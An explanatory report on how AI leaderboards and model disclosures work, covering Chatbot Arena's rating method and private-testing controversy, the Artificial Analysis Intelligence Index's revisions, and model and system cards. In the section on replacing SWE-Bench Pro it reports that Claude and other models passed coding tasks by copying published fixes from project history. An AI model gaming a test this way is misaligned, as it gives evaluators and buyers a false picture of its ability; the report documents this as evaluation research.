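A model rated 1300 should therefore beat one rated 1200 in 64 percent of votes that aren't ties (1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)) ≈ 0.64). A model with a 20-point lead should win only 53 percent of them. Software searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models' ratings can be compared even if the models never faced each other, provided a chain of shared opponents connects them.

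### Adjusting for length and formatting

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long and neatly laid out. In August 2024 the research group then running the site published a second ranking that adjusts for this. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method, which adds four style differences to the Bradley-Terry calculation: length, headers, bold text and lists. In logarithmic form, with β for a model's strength, *z* for a style difference and γ for its weight:

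ln(P/(1 − P)) = β_A − β_B + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + γ₄*z*₄

The calculation first divides each difference by the two answers' combined total. If one answer has 20 tokens (words or word fragments) and the other has 40, the length difference is 20/60, or 0.33. If they have 500 and 520 tokens, it is only 0.02. The calculation then uses the votes to estimate the models' strengths and the style weights together, so wins that can be explained by the length and layout of a model's answers no longer raise its estimated strength.

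Length had by far the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headers and bold. If length differences are measured in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56 percent of votes when the two models are equally strong.

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
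| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, fell furthest. OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini dropped five places, while two of Anthropic's models rose. A version of GPT-4o stayed first.

LMSYS acknowledged that the adjustment could also remove deserved credit. Working through a problem step by step makes an answer longer and may also make it better, and votes alone cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, the operator later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

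### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. According to Wikipedia's *Arena (AI platform)*, one of them, Llama 4 Maverick, beat GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on the ranking. Press reports at the time put it in second place. But voters had judged a version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which differed from the model Meta released for download. After the operator tested the released version, press reports put it in 32nd place.

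The operator said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". The operator published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, added the released model to the site and promised to revise its policy.

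The policy at the time already limited the public ranking to models that outsiders could use, a rule set out a year earlier in LMSYS (2024). But the policy did not require developers to confirm that the version on the site was the one they would release.

### What The Leaderboard Illusion found

The same month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) argued that the ranking favoured a few large developers. The study combined data from several sources, covering 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the ranking. The team began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

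To find private tests, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. By this count, Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10. Meta tested another 16 on the site's ranking for image understanding. They found no private tests by academic labs. Some attributions may be wrong, because models do not always identify their maker correctly. The period also happened to include Meta's preparations for a launch.

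Private tests also give developers data, because the site sends users' requests to their servers. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of the data and Google 19.2 percent, while the 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7 percent. A model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34 percent of a day's battles, compared with up to 3.3 percent for a model from the startup Reka.

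These requests can help a developer prepare because many recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3 percent reappeared word for word in January. To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the Arena. They compared each with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge.

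| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30 percent | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70 percent | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate rose 112 percent in relative terms, while the score on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, fell slightly. This suggests the models had become better at Arena-style requests without an increase in their knowledge.

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the operator's code listed only 47 as retired. Retirement can distort ratings because users' requests change over time. English prompts, for example, fell from over 80 percent to nearly 50 percent in less than two years. In one simulation, model B beat model D 90 percent of the time on one kind of task but only 20 percent on another. When D retired before the second kind became common, B was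 ranked too high because of its early wins.

### Why the best of 27 looks better than it is

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants, each with a true rating of 1300, and publishes the one that scores highest. Each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points, which takes about 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents. A single variant has only a 2 percent chance of scoring at least 20 points too high by luck, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 46 percent. The published variant scores about 1320 on average.

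| Equally good variants tested | Average error of the best score (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 50 | 22 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten variants. More votes reduce the gain, because quadrupling the number of votes halves the standard error. If the operator combines the test votes with an equal number of new ones, the average error falls from 20 points to 10, and a rating based only on new votes doesn't have this error.

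Real variants also differ in quality, so a developer that picks the highest-scoring one is partly picking a better model. Nobody outside Meta knows how its 27 variants scored or how much the scores influenced its choice.

### The operator's reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena (the operator's name at the time) disputed most of the paper's findings. The paper's simulation showed a gain of 100 points or more from private testing, but LMArena objected that this was not evidence about the Arena because Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of the variants' ratings themselves. The objection is valid because a wider spread automatically produces a larger gain, and the paper gives inconsistent figures, with 10 variants adding about 100 points in one passage and 20 variants adding about 50 in another.

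LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which disappears as new votes arrive. That is close to the 14 points calculated above for 50 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each. But the gain could still be present at launch. LMArena's rules at the time allowed a rating to be published after 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing, so a model's first public rating could rest entirely on the votes that had led its developer to choose it. With 27 equally good variants, the average error at that point would be about 16 points.

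Singh and colleagues had also submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. This does not answer the criticism, because a developer that can submit identical copies and publish the higher score benefits from that noise.

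On unequal treatment, LMArena said that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. The 2024 policy openly allowed private tests and private results, but it did not mention testing many variants at once, and LMArena promised to add this to the policy. A small lab reading the old policy could easily have missed the advantage Meta was using.

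LMArena also said that open models made up 40.9 percent of the ranking, not 8.8 percent. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. The lower figure counts only models that meet stricter conditions for open source. Including open-weight models raises the paper's figure to 38.6 percent. Neither figure changes the estimate that Google and OpenAI together received almost 40 percent of the data. LMArena confirmed that it showed the best models more often, which it said improved the site for users.

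The objection to the training experiment is partly right. ArenaHard uses an AI judge and fixed questions, so a 112 percent gain there does not mean the same gain in human votes. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings of existing models closely match the Arena's, but training on Arena data could still raise the two scores by different amounts. The experiment is still reasonable evidence that the data helps with the kind of request Arena users make.

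In its broader defence, LMArena argued that private testing helps developers find their best model. This is true if Arena voters want what other users want. Llama 4 Maverick is a reason to doubt that they do, because the version Meta customised for human preference did much better in the votes than the version it released.

### Which rules changed

The operator adopted some of the critics' proposals and rejected others. The table compares the five main proposals with the policy in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, which Arena updated in April 2026.

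| Proposal by Singh and colleagues | Arena's policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant, with no withdrawals | Developers still get private results and can withdraw unreleased models |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed number, only "our system's constraints" |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Show uncertain models more often to settle their ratings | Usually equal chances, with adjustments |
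| List all retired models | A public list |

A limit of three would still leave an average error of about 8 points in the example above, but that is much less than 20.

If Arena tested a model before release, it now marks the model's rating as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. LMArena first proposed this only for developers that tested more than ten models in parallel. The change addresses the selection effect, although readers still have to notice the label.

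Arena also closed the loophole that Meta had used. A developer that wants a rating on launch day, before its model is generally available, must confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it will release. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. A newer version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps this rule and still allows developers to test several variants. Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, the developer can't stop the test or prevent Arena from publishing the result.

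Arena also now prints a range of plausible ranks beside each model's position, which makes small leads look less important. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire confidence interval lies above its own. Two identical copies of a model with overlapping intervals would therefore have overlapping ranges, even if several other models were listed between them.

LMArena has weakened its commitment to open data. Its *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised to publish every vote behind the public ranking from July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce the ranking. The 2026 policies promise only "a fraction" of the data.

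### Who pays for the ranking

In its first years the project relied on gifts, which LMSYS described as having "no strings attached". *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the project's research paper, thanked Google and Microsoft, among other supporters. Both companies had models or investments at stake in the ranking.

Arena now has private investors and paying customers. It raised $150 million in January 2026 in a round led by Felicis and the University of California's investment office (Cooley, *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A*, 2026). In October it raised another $200 million, led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) put its revenue from paid evaluations at $100 million a year. This funding creates a conflict of interest,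 reflected in the headline of TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*, because a customer that dislikes a new rule can buy its evaluations elsewhere.

TechCrunch also reports that the ranking influences product launches and publicity. Leading models still appear on it quickly, but often just after they are announced. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a first coding score for GPT-5.6 Sol on 10 July 2026, the day after OpenAI announced the model, and a text rating only on 31 July. Claude Opus 5 appeared three days after the date of its system card, and Claude Fable 5.1 one day after. These models' public Arena ratings came too late for the original launch tables but could still be used in later publicity.

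### Why the operator could change what developers could not

A developer that tested one variant while its rivals tested 27 would have given up the points gained by luck, the chance to find a better variant and some of the data. Cohere's share of the prompts that Singh and colleagues tracked rose from 5.9 percent with one variant to 19.4 percent with three. Because the tests were anonymous, buyers could not tell who had held back, so restraint would have earned no credit and a joint promise to stop would have been hard to enforce. The situation resembles the prisoner's dilemma in the two-developer game, where testing many variants is the better choice whatever the rival does.

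Cohere is the only developer known to have wanted a change. It complained to the operator in November 2024, and its researchers published their findings when they thought the response was inadequate. They also ran private tests themselves to measure the benefit. There is no similar evidence that Meta, Google or OpenAI wanted to stop private testing and continued only because of their rivals. They may have continued because they found the tests useful.

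The operator did not need any developer to agree. It holds the votes and calculates every rating, so a new formula applies to all models on the same day. In May 2026, for example, Arena began counting votes from a new kind of battle that starts in the middle of an ordinary chat. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena corrected for both biases in the same way as it had for length. In October it changed how it scores agents' use of the command line, and many models changed position. A developer that objected could try to withdraw, but its rivals would still be on the ranking.

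Arena has been more cautious about changing its rules on private tests. Labelling a score as preliminary does developers little harm, but publishing every failed variant could embarrass them, and strictly limiting private tests would take away a service they value. Revenue may explain this caution, but Arena also defended private testing before it had a large business to protect.

Singh and colleagues suggested the smaller step of disclosing how many variants a developer tested before launch. Arena could print that number beside each preliminary rating without revealing any variant's score. A reader who saw "27 variants, 2,000 votes" would know that a lead of 10 or 15 points might be luck.

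## The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index: an outside firm that decides which tests count

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, chooses the test questions itself rather than leaving the choice to users, as Chatbot Arena does. It runs each model on a set of benchmarks and publishes a weighted average called the Intelligence Index. The firm revised that set five times in 2026 without needing any developer's agreement. Hugging Face ran a similar ranking for open models between 2023 and 2025.

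### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard grew out of an internal project to compare published models. Hugging Face recalls that developers reported scores without code to reproduce them and often chose prompts that suited their own models. Its engineers therefore ran every model themselves, with the same questions in the same order. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), results were public and permanent once a developer submitted a model. A developer that submitted 27 variants would have made all 27 scores public.

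When Hugging Face replaced all the leaderboard's tests in June 2024, it cited saturation, contamination and errors. The setup for GSM8K, a set of math word problems, treated a colon as the end of an answer, which unfairly lowered the scores of models that wrote long explanations.

Hugging Face also changed how it averaged the tests, to discount points a model could get by guessing. Random guessing scores about 50 on a test with two options per question, so the new formula counts 50 or less as 0 and rescales the range from 50 to 100 to run from 0 to 100. Suppose model A scores 0 on a test with free-form answers and 52 on a two-option test, while model B scores 10 and 40. A leads on the plain average by 26 to 25. Under the new formula, A's 52 becomes 4 and B's 40 becomes 0, so B leads by 5 to 2.

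One program graded every model, so a mistake in it could affect every score. In February 2025 Hugging Face found that the program had rejected some correct answers to hard mathematics problems because of their formatting. It rescored 3,751 submissions. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that the average on that test rose by 4.66 points and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. Hugging Face could at least correct every score at once, which nobody could have done if developers had calculated their scores separately.

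The leaderboard stopped taking submissions on 13 March 2025, when its second version had results for 4,576 models. Its creators said it had become obsolete because models were improving at reasoning and at working as agents, and its six tests assessed neither. In a post on Hugging Face's site the next day, burtenshaw welcomed the many specialised leaderboards that remained, because the field would no longer be "leaning on a single company". A user replied that the old leaderboard had only needed new tests every few months. Running new tests would have taken a lot of computing time for a service that relied on the spare capacity of Hugging Face's research computers.

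### How the Intelligence Index works

Artificial Analysis covers both closed and open models. For version 5 of the index, it runs each model on nine benchmarks, multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. FrontierCode 2.0 has a weight of 0.15, so Claude Opus 5.5's score of 46 percent on it adds 6.9 points to the model's total of 58.

The table combines the weights in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* with the models that led when version 5 came out. "Private" means the questions or the answers are not public.

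| Benchmark | Task | Weight (percent) | Private | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15 | Yes | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Business workflows | 5 | Yes | Gemini 4 Argon |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5 | No | Muse Wonder Full |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15 | Yes | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 10 | No | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
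| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks | 15 | No | GPT-6 Astra |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics research problems | 10 | Yes | GPT-6 Astra |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, partly scored on avoiding wrong answers | 15 | Yes | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert-level academic questions | 10 | No | Claude Opus 5.5 |

The private tests make up 60 percent of the index's weight. Artificial Analysis built two of them, AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, which together account for 30 percent.

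### Five revisions in ten months

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main additions | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | AA-Omniscience, GDPval-AA, CritPt | AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench, MMLU-Pro |
| 4.1 | 16 June | Harder versions of three tests | IFBench |
| 4.2 | 4 September | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond |
| 4.3 | September or October | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA | τ³-Banking |
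| 5 | 27 October | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, the original HLE |

The January revision shifted the index from exam questions toward what VentureBeat described as work that people get paid to do. It also made the index harder. The Decoder reported that the top score fell from 73 to 50.

Even the new tests did not last long. GDPval-AA, which covers practical tasks from 44 professions, joined the index in January. By June it had a weight of 20 percent, more than any other test, according to Artificial Analysis's (2026) announcement of version 4.1. The firm cut that weight to 10 percent in version 4.3 and removed the test in version 5. It said it dropped IFBench and GPQA Diamond because they were saturated, but it did not explain why it removed GDPval-AA. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) observes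 that the field knows much better how to raise scores than how to build meaningful tests for the best models.

Almost every revision of the index gave more weight to private material. Going by the published weights, the share was 18 percent in version 4.1. It then rose to 40, 45 and finally 60 percent. In September Artificial Analysis said it wanted to make the index harder for developers to game.

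In the same announcement, the firm said it had "deliberately held back updates" to keep the index stable through several major launches. Waiting made sense because a revision changes scores even when the models stay the same. Each model below lost between 10 and 13 points.

| Model | Score under version 4.1 | Score under version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 |
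| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 55 | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | 38 |

A developer that launched a model just after such a change would have had to announce a lower score than a rival had announced for a weaker model a month earlier. But delaying the change kept saturated tests in the average. The firm rescores older models, so its own charts stay consistent, but it cannot update other companies' announcements. With version 5 it introduced a separate Progress Index, which tracks models over time on one continuous scale.

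Smaller corrections need less caution. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade answers on three of its tests, and most scores changed by less than a point.

### The gap between closed and open-weight models

The choice of tests also affects conclusions about the whole industry. In July, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 scored 57, three points behind the leader, and Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) announced that "the frontier has opened up". In October, Artificial Analysis reported that the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model had widened from 3 points under version 4.3 of the index to 12 under version 5.

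Removing easy problems from a test can widen the gap between two models' scores even if their answers don't change. CritPt v2 has 70 physics problems, but the index leaves out 30 that seven leading models solved on every attempt. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61, a gap of 11 points. If both models can also solve the other 30, they would score about 84 and 78 on the full set, a gap of 6 points. Leaving out the easy problems makes the index better at separating strong models, but a 12-point gap under version 5 does not indicate four times the difference in ability of a 3-point gap under version 4.3.

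The subjects tested also mattered. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by 31 points on HLE-Diamond and 25 on Terminal-Bench-Science. After weighting, these two tests account for 3.1 and 3.75 points, or more than half of the 12-point gap.

Both of those tests are public, but training on public questions is probably not the main reason open-weight models did worse on the new private tests. If it were, Kimi K3.1 Pro should have done relatively well on HLE-Diamond, whose questions come from a test released in early 2025.

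Calling Kimi K3.1 Pro an open-weight model at that date is also problematic, because Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The best downloadable models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, which put them 26 points behind. The earlier 3-point gap probably depended on Kimi K3.1 Pro as well. When version 4.3 came out, two models led with 53, and the firm listed no open-weight model among the top six, the lowest of which scored 47.

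### How replacing SWE-Bench Pro changed a ranking

SWE-Bench Pro was part of a different ranking by the same firm, the Coding Agent Index, which scores a model together with the coding tool that runs it. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists a hard subset of SWE-Bench Pro as one of three tests in the first version, from May 2026. The firm replaced it with DeepSWE in June because models were copying fixes.

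The swap changed the order at the top. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76, passing Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on the SWE-Bench Pro subset. Because the three tests are weighted equally, an 11-point gain in the average means Codex scored about 33 points higher on DeepSWE.

Datacurve, the company that made DeepSWE, had helped make the case against the older test, SWE-Bench Pro. In May VentureBeat reported Datacurve's finding that Claude was passing SWE-Bench Pro tasks by reading the solution in the project's saved history. Datacurve had an interest in finding faults in the older test because it was promoting a new one, but Artificial Analysis also found models copying solutions this way.

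DeepSWE stayed in the coding index for about four months. In October Artificial Analysis replaced it with FrontierCode, from the coding-tool company Cognition, and a month later moved to FrontierCode 2.0. The firm now also checks for cheating and gives a score of zero to any attempt that copies a published solution.

### Reporting cost beside the score

Researchers outside the big developers had asked for cost figures before the index included them. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor et al., 2024) argued that evaluations of AI agents should report cost alongside accuracy, because a developer can raise accuracy just by calling a model many times.

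When Artificial Analysis released version 4.0 in January, it published the total cost of running each model on the index. GPT-5.2, the leader, cost $2,322, and Gemini 3 Pro, two points behind, cost $988. In June the firm added the average cost, time and number of output tokens per task. Buyers can learn more from these averages than from the ranking, as the figures for version 5 show.

| Model and effort setting | Index score | Cost per task |
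|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum | 55 | $1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 |

The effort setting controls how much a model works on a problem before it answers. Claude Opus 5.5 leads if cost doesn't matter. At about a dollar per task, it scores 35 points, while GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 for 29 cents more.

Costs, like scores, cannot be compared between versions of the index. Claude Fable 5.1 cost $7.63 per task under version 4.3 and $13.04 under version 5, which has different tasks.

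It is unclear how far developers have adopted this norm in their own launch charts. LLM Reference's *AA Coding Agent Index* (2026) notes that OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 quoted scores at maximum reasoning effort, which is usually the most expensive setting. Showing cost helps developers whose models are cheap, so those with expensive models have a reason to leave it out. When a developer doesn't publish cost figures, buyers can look up the firm's.

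### Who can check a private test?

*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025), which examines rankings of medical language models, suggests private or regularly refreshed tests as a remedy for contamination. Readers then have to trust whoever runs the tests. OpenAI could find the faults in about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks because it could read them, but nobody outside Cognition and its partners can check the 132 tasks in FrontierCode 2.0 that way.

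Private tests do contain errors. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience in October, it corrected or removed ambiguous or wrong questions that had counted toward the index until then. After these and other changes, models scored two points lower on average. The firm also released a sample of the questions, selected so that models score about the same on it as on the private set. Outsiders can at least look for bad questions in the sample and estimate how common they are in the rest.

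The tests are also not completely secret. The firm has to send the questions to a developer's servers when it tests a closed model through the developer's online service, although it can keep the answers private. FrontierCode's tasks come from real open-source projects whose original fixes may be online, so its graders also check for copied solutions.

Hugging Face has taken the opposite approach. In February 2026 it launched a system in which benchmark pages host their own rankings, anyone can submit a model's score, and a badge marks results that others can reproduce. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) presents this as an alternative to "black-box leaderboards". According to InfoQ, early reactions were few but mostly positive. The system makes mistakes much easier to find, but it works best with public questions, which developers can train on, so it cannot replace private tests for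 comparing the strongest models.

### Commercial ties and the choice of weights

Some of the companies that supply tests have a stake in the results. Scale AI, which helped make HLE-Diamond, sells training data to AI developers. Cognition sells the coding tool Devin, and Artificial Analysis compares Devin with rival tools on an index that draws a third of its score from Cognition's own benchmark. Artificial Analysis offers services as well as free rankings, and in November it launched a benchmark with Google DeepMind, whose models it ranks. None of this shows that anyone has skewed a score, but readers could better judge the risk if Artificial Analysis listed, next to its ranking, the ranked companies that pay it.

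The firm calls its methodology independent and publishes the weights, the number of times it repeats each test and many of its prompts. Readers can use these to recalculate the average, but not to recheck private scores. The firm also has to use developers' models as graders. Since August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna has graded answers on several tests that OpenAI's models take. Artificial Analysis says it chose Luna because its grades agreed closely with human judgement. The risk of favouritism is small when the grader only decides whether an answer matches the correct one, and larger when it judges the quality of a report.

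The choice of weights is a matter of judgment. Version 4.3 gave 30 percent to agents and 20 percent to scientific reasoning, while version 5 gives 25 percent each to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Six models each lead at least one of the nine tests, so a company that mainly wants to automate office workflows can look at the row for that work and ignore the total.

Artificial Analysis also has to choose how to score a test. For AutomationBench, it gives partial credit for each objective a model completes, but gives zero for the whole task if the model breaks a safety rule. GPT-6 Astra led with 68.5 percent, and the firm named Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3 as Astra's nearest rivals. When the firm counted only fully completed workflows, Astra scored 41.6 percent, and the rivals it named were two Claude models. A business that needs the whole job done would prefer the second measure,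 but only the first counts in the index.

### How developers and others use it

Independent writers use the index to compare models, so they don't have to ask developers for comparable scores. Willison (2026) called a small Qwen model "astonishing" because it matched GPT-5.6 Luna's score, and Raschka shows the overall score beside each design in a gallery of open models.

Developers use it more selectively. OpenAI cited the Coding Agent Index when it launched GPT-5.6 in July, soon after the revision that had raised its previous model's score by 11 points. Anthropic put FrontierCode 2.0 in its main results table for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, a few weeks after the test was added to the Intelligence Index. The test's inclusion may have encouraged that choice, but Cognition had released the test on the same day as version 5, and Anthropic's models already ranked first on it.

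## Model cards and system cards: what developers disclose about their scores

Artificial Analysis publishes how it runs its tests, but only a developer knows how it produced the scores in its own launch announcement. Developers disclose some of this in a model card, a document that describes a model, its intended uses and its test results. Leading developers now usually publish a longer version called a system card, which also reports safety tests. A developer can publish either document even if its rivals don't, and still report the same kinds of scores as they do, so this norm should be easier to start than a new scoring rule. Getting developers to publish on time and in enough detail has been harder.

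### The original proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish one or two pages with each model they release, in nine sections: basic details, intended uses, factors that affect performance, metrics, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. Eight of the nine researchers worked at Google.

Mitchell and colleagues mainly asked for results broken down by group and condition, because an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a smile detector correctly classifies 95 percent of 800 photographs of younger people and 70 percent of 200 photographs of older people. Its overall accuracy is 90 percent, which doesn't show the gap between the two groups. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted results for combinations of groups. Their example card for a real smile detector showed that it wrongly labelled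 older men as smiling much more often than it did other people.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommended confidence intervals and a new card for each new version of a model. Its second example card covers a program that detects toxic comments. Version 1 of the program performed poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 did much better, so a card for one version would have misled users of the other.

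Developers took up the idea without any agreement among themselves. Google's sister company Jigsaw had built the toxicity program, OpenAI published a card for its GPT-2 language model in 2019, and Hugging Face made the card the main page for each model it hosts. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card. Mitchell and colleagues had predicted that developers would have a reason to publish cards, because cards would help customers find a suitable model. Mitchell and colleagues also warned that a card's accuracy depends on the people who write it, and doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results.

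### Which parts survived

Model cards still describe intended and unsuitable uses. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, for example, warns against relying on the model for high-stakes decisions in medicine, law or finance without human oversight. Developers also still report test results, although they choose which to include. They drop saturated tests, and some now add scores that penalise wrong answers.

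System cards are now arranged mostly by type of danger rather than around breakdowns by group, because their main purpose is to show whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI reported in its card for o3 and o4-mini that neither model reached its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Developers define these categories themselves and can remove them. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped assessing persuasion as a category before release, whereas xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a section on harmful manipulation.

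Information about training data has mostly disappeared. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that some data would be secret, but asked for at least basic details of the groups it covered. OpenAI disclosed only that it had trained o3 on public information, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scored that statement 0 on disclosure of how OpenAI acquired its data.

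### Late and missing cards in 2025

In July 2023, several leading developers promised the White House to publish reports on major new models more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to include safety evaluations and significant limitations. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of developers that included xAI made a similar promise about risk assessments. There was no fine for breaking either promise, and three releases in 2025 showed how much discretion developers still had.

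| Model | Launched in 2025 | Card | Developer's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Late March | 16 April | The model was a preview, with a fuller report due later |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April | None at launch, none planned | It was "not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July | 20 August | None given |

Google told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested Gemini before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, found that Google still had not published one a week later. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which Google published later, was six pages long. In it, Google promised one detailed technical report per model family, after the models became generally available. Google denied that it had broken its commitments.

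Google might have wanted to wait for a final report because the model was a preview, but that does not explain the lack of a short card at launch, since people were already using the model and Google said it had completed the tests. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who suspected that the testing was unfinished. He also pointed out that a report for each model family could miss specialised versions that behave differently, the problem Mitchell and colleagues had illustrated with the toxicity program.

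OpenAI had a better case under the wording of the White House promise, because its o3 and o4-mini models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But it also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, in which it had found some risks during safety testing, though below its limit for release. Without a report on GPT-4.1, outsiders could not tell whether those risks had grown.

xAI did not answer Fortune's questions about Grok 4. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities but gave no results, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. An Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, called the omission "reckless". xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed in August and was the company's first, according to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*.

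Criticism probably helped get the two late cards published, but it did not stop either launch. In terms of the two-developer game, the penalty *f* for skipping a card was apparently smaller than the value of releasing a model on schedule.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured disclosure more broadly since 2023. Their index scores each developer on 100 indicators, which cover how it built its main model, the model itself, and how people use that model. A developer gets one point for each indicator it has disclosed enough about, and can contest its score before publication.

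| Edition | Developers | Average | Highest | How researchers got the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Asked developers for reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Asked for reports, and searched for six developers |

The rise in 2024 happened partly because a private group of academics asked competing companies to disclose more, though it had no power to compel them. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same indicators as the first edition, but this time the researchers contacted 19 developers, and 14 supplied reports. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that developers made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators.

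The fall in the average score in 2025 is harder to interpret because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators, made several existing ones stricter, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. All four did badly. Without them the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop from 58.

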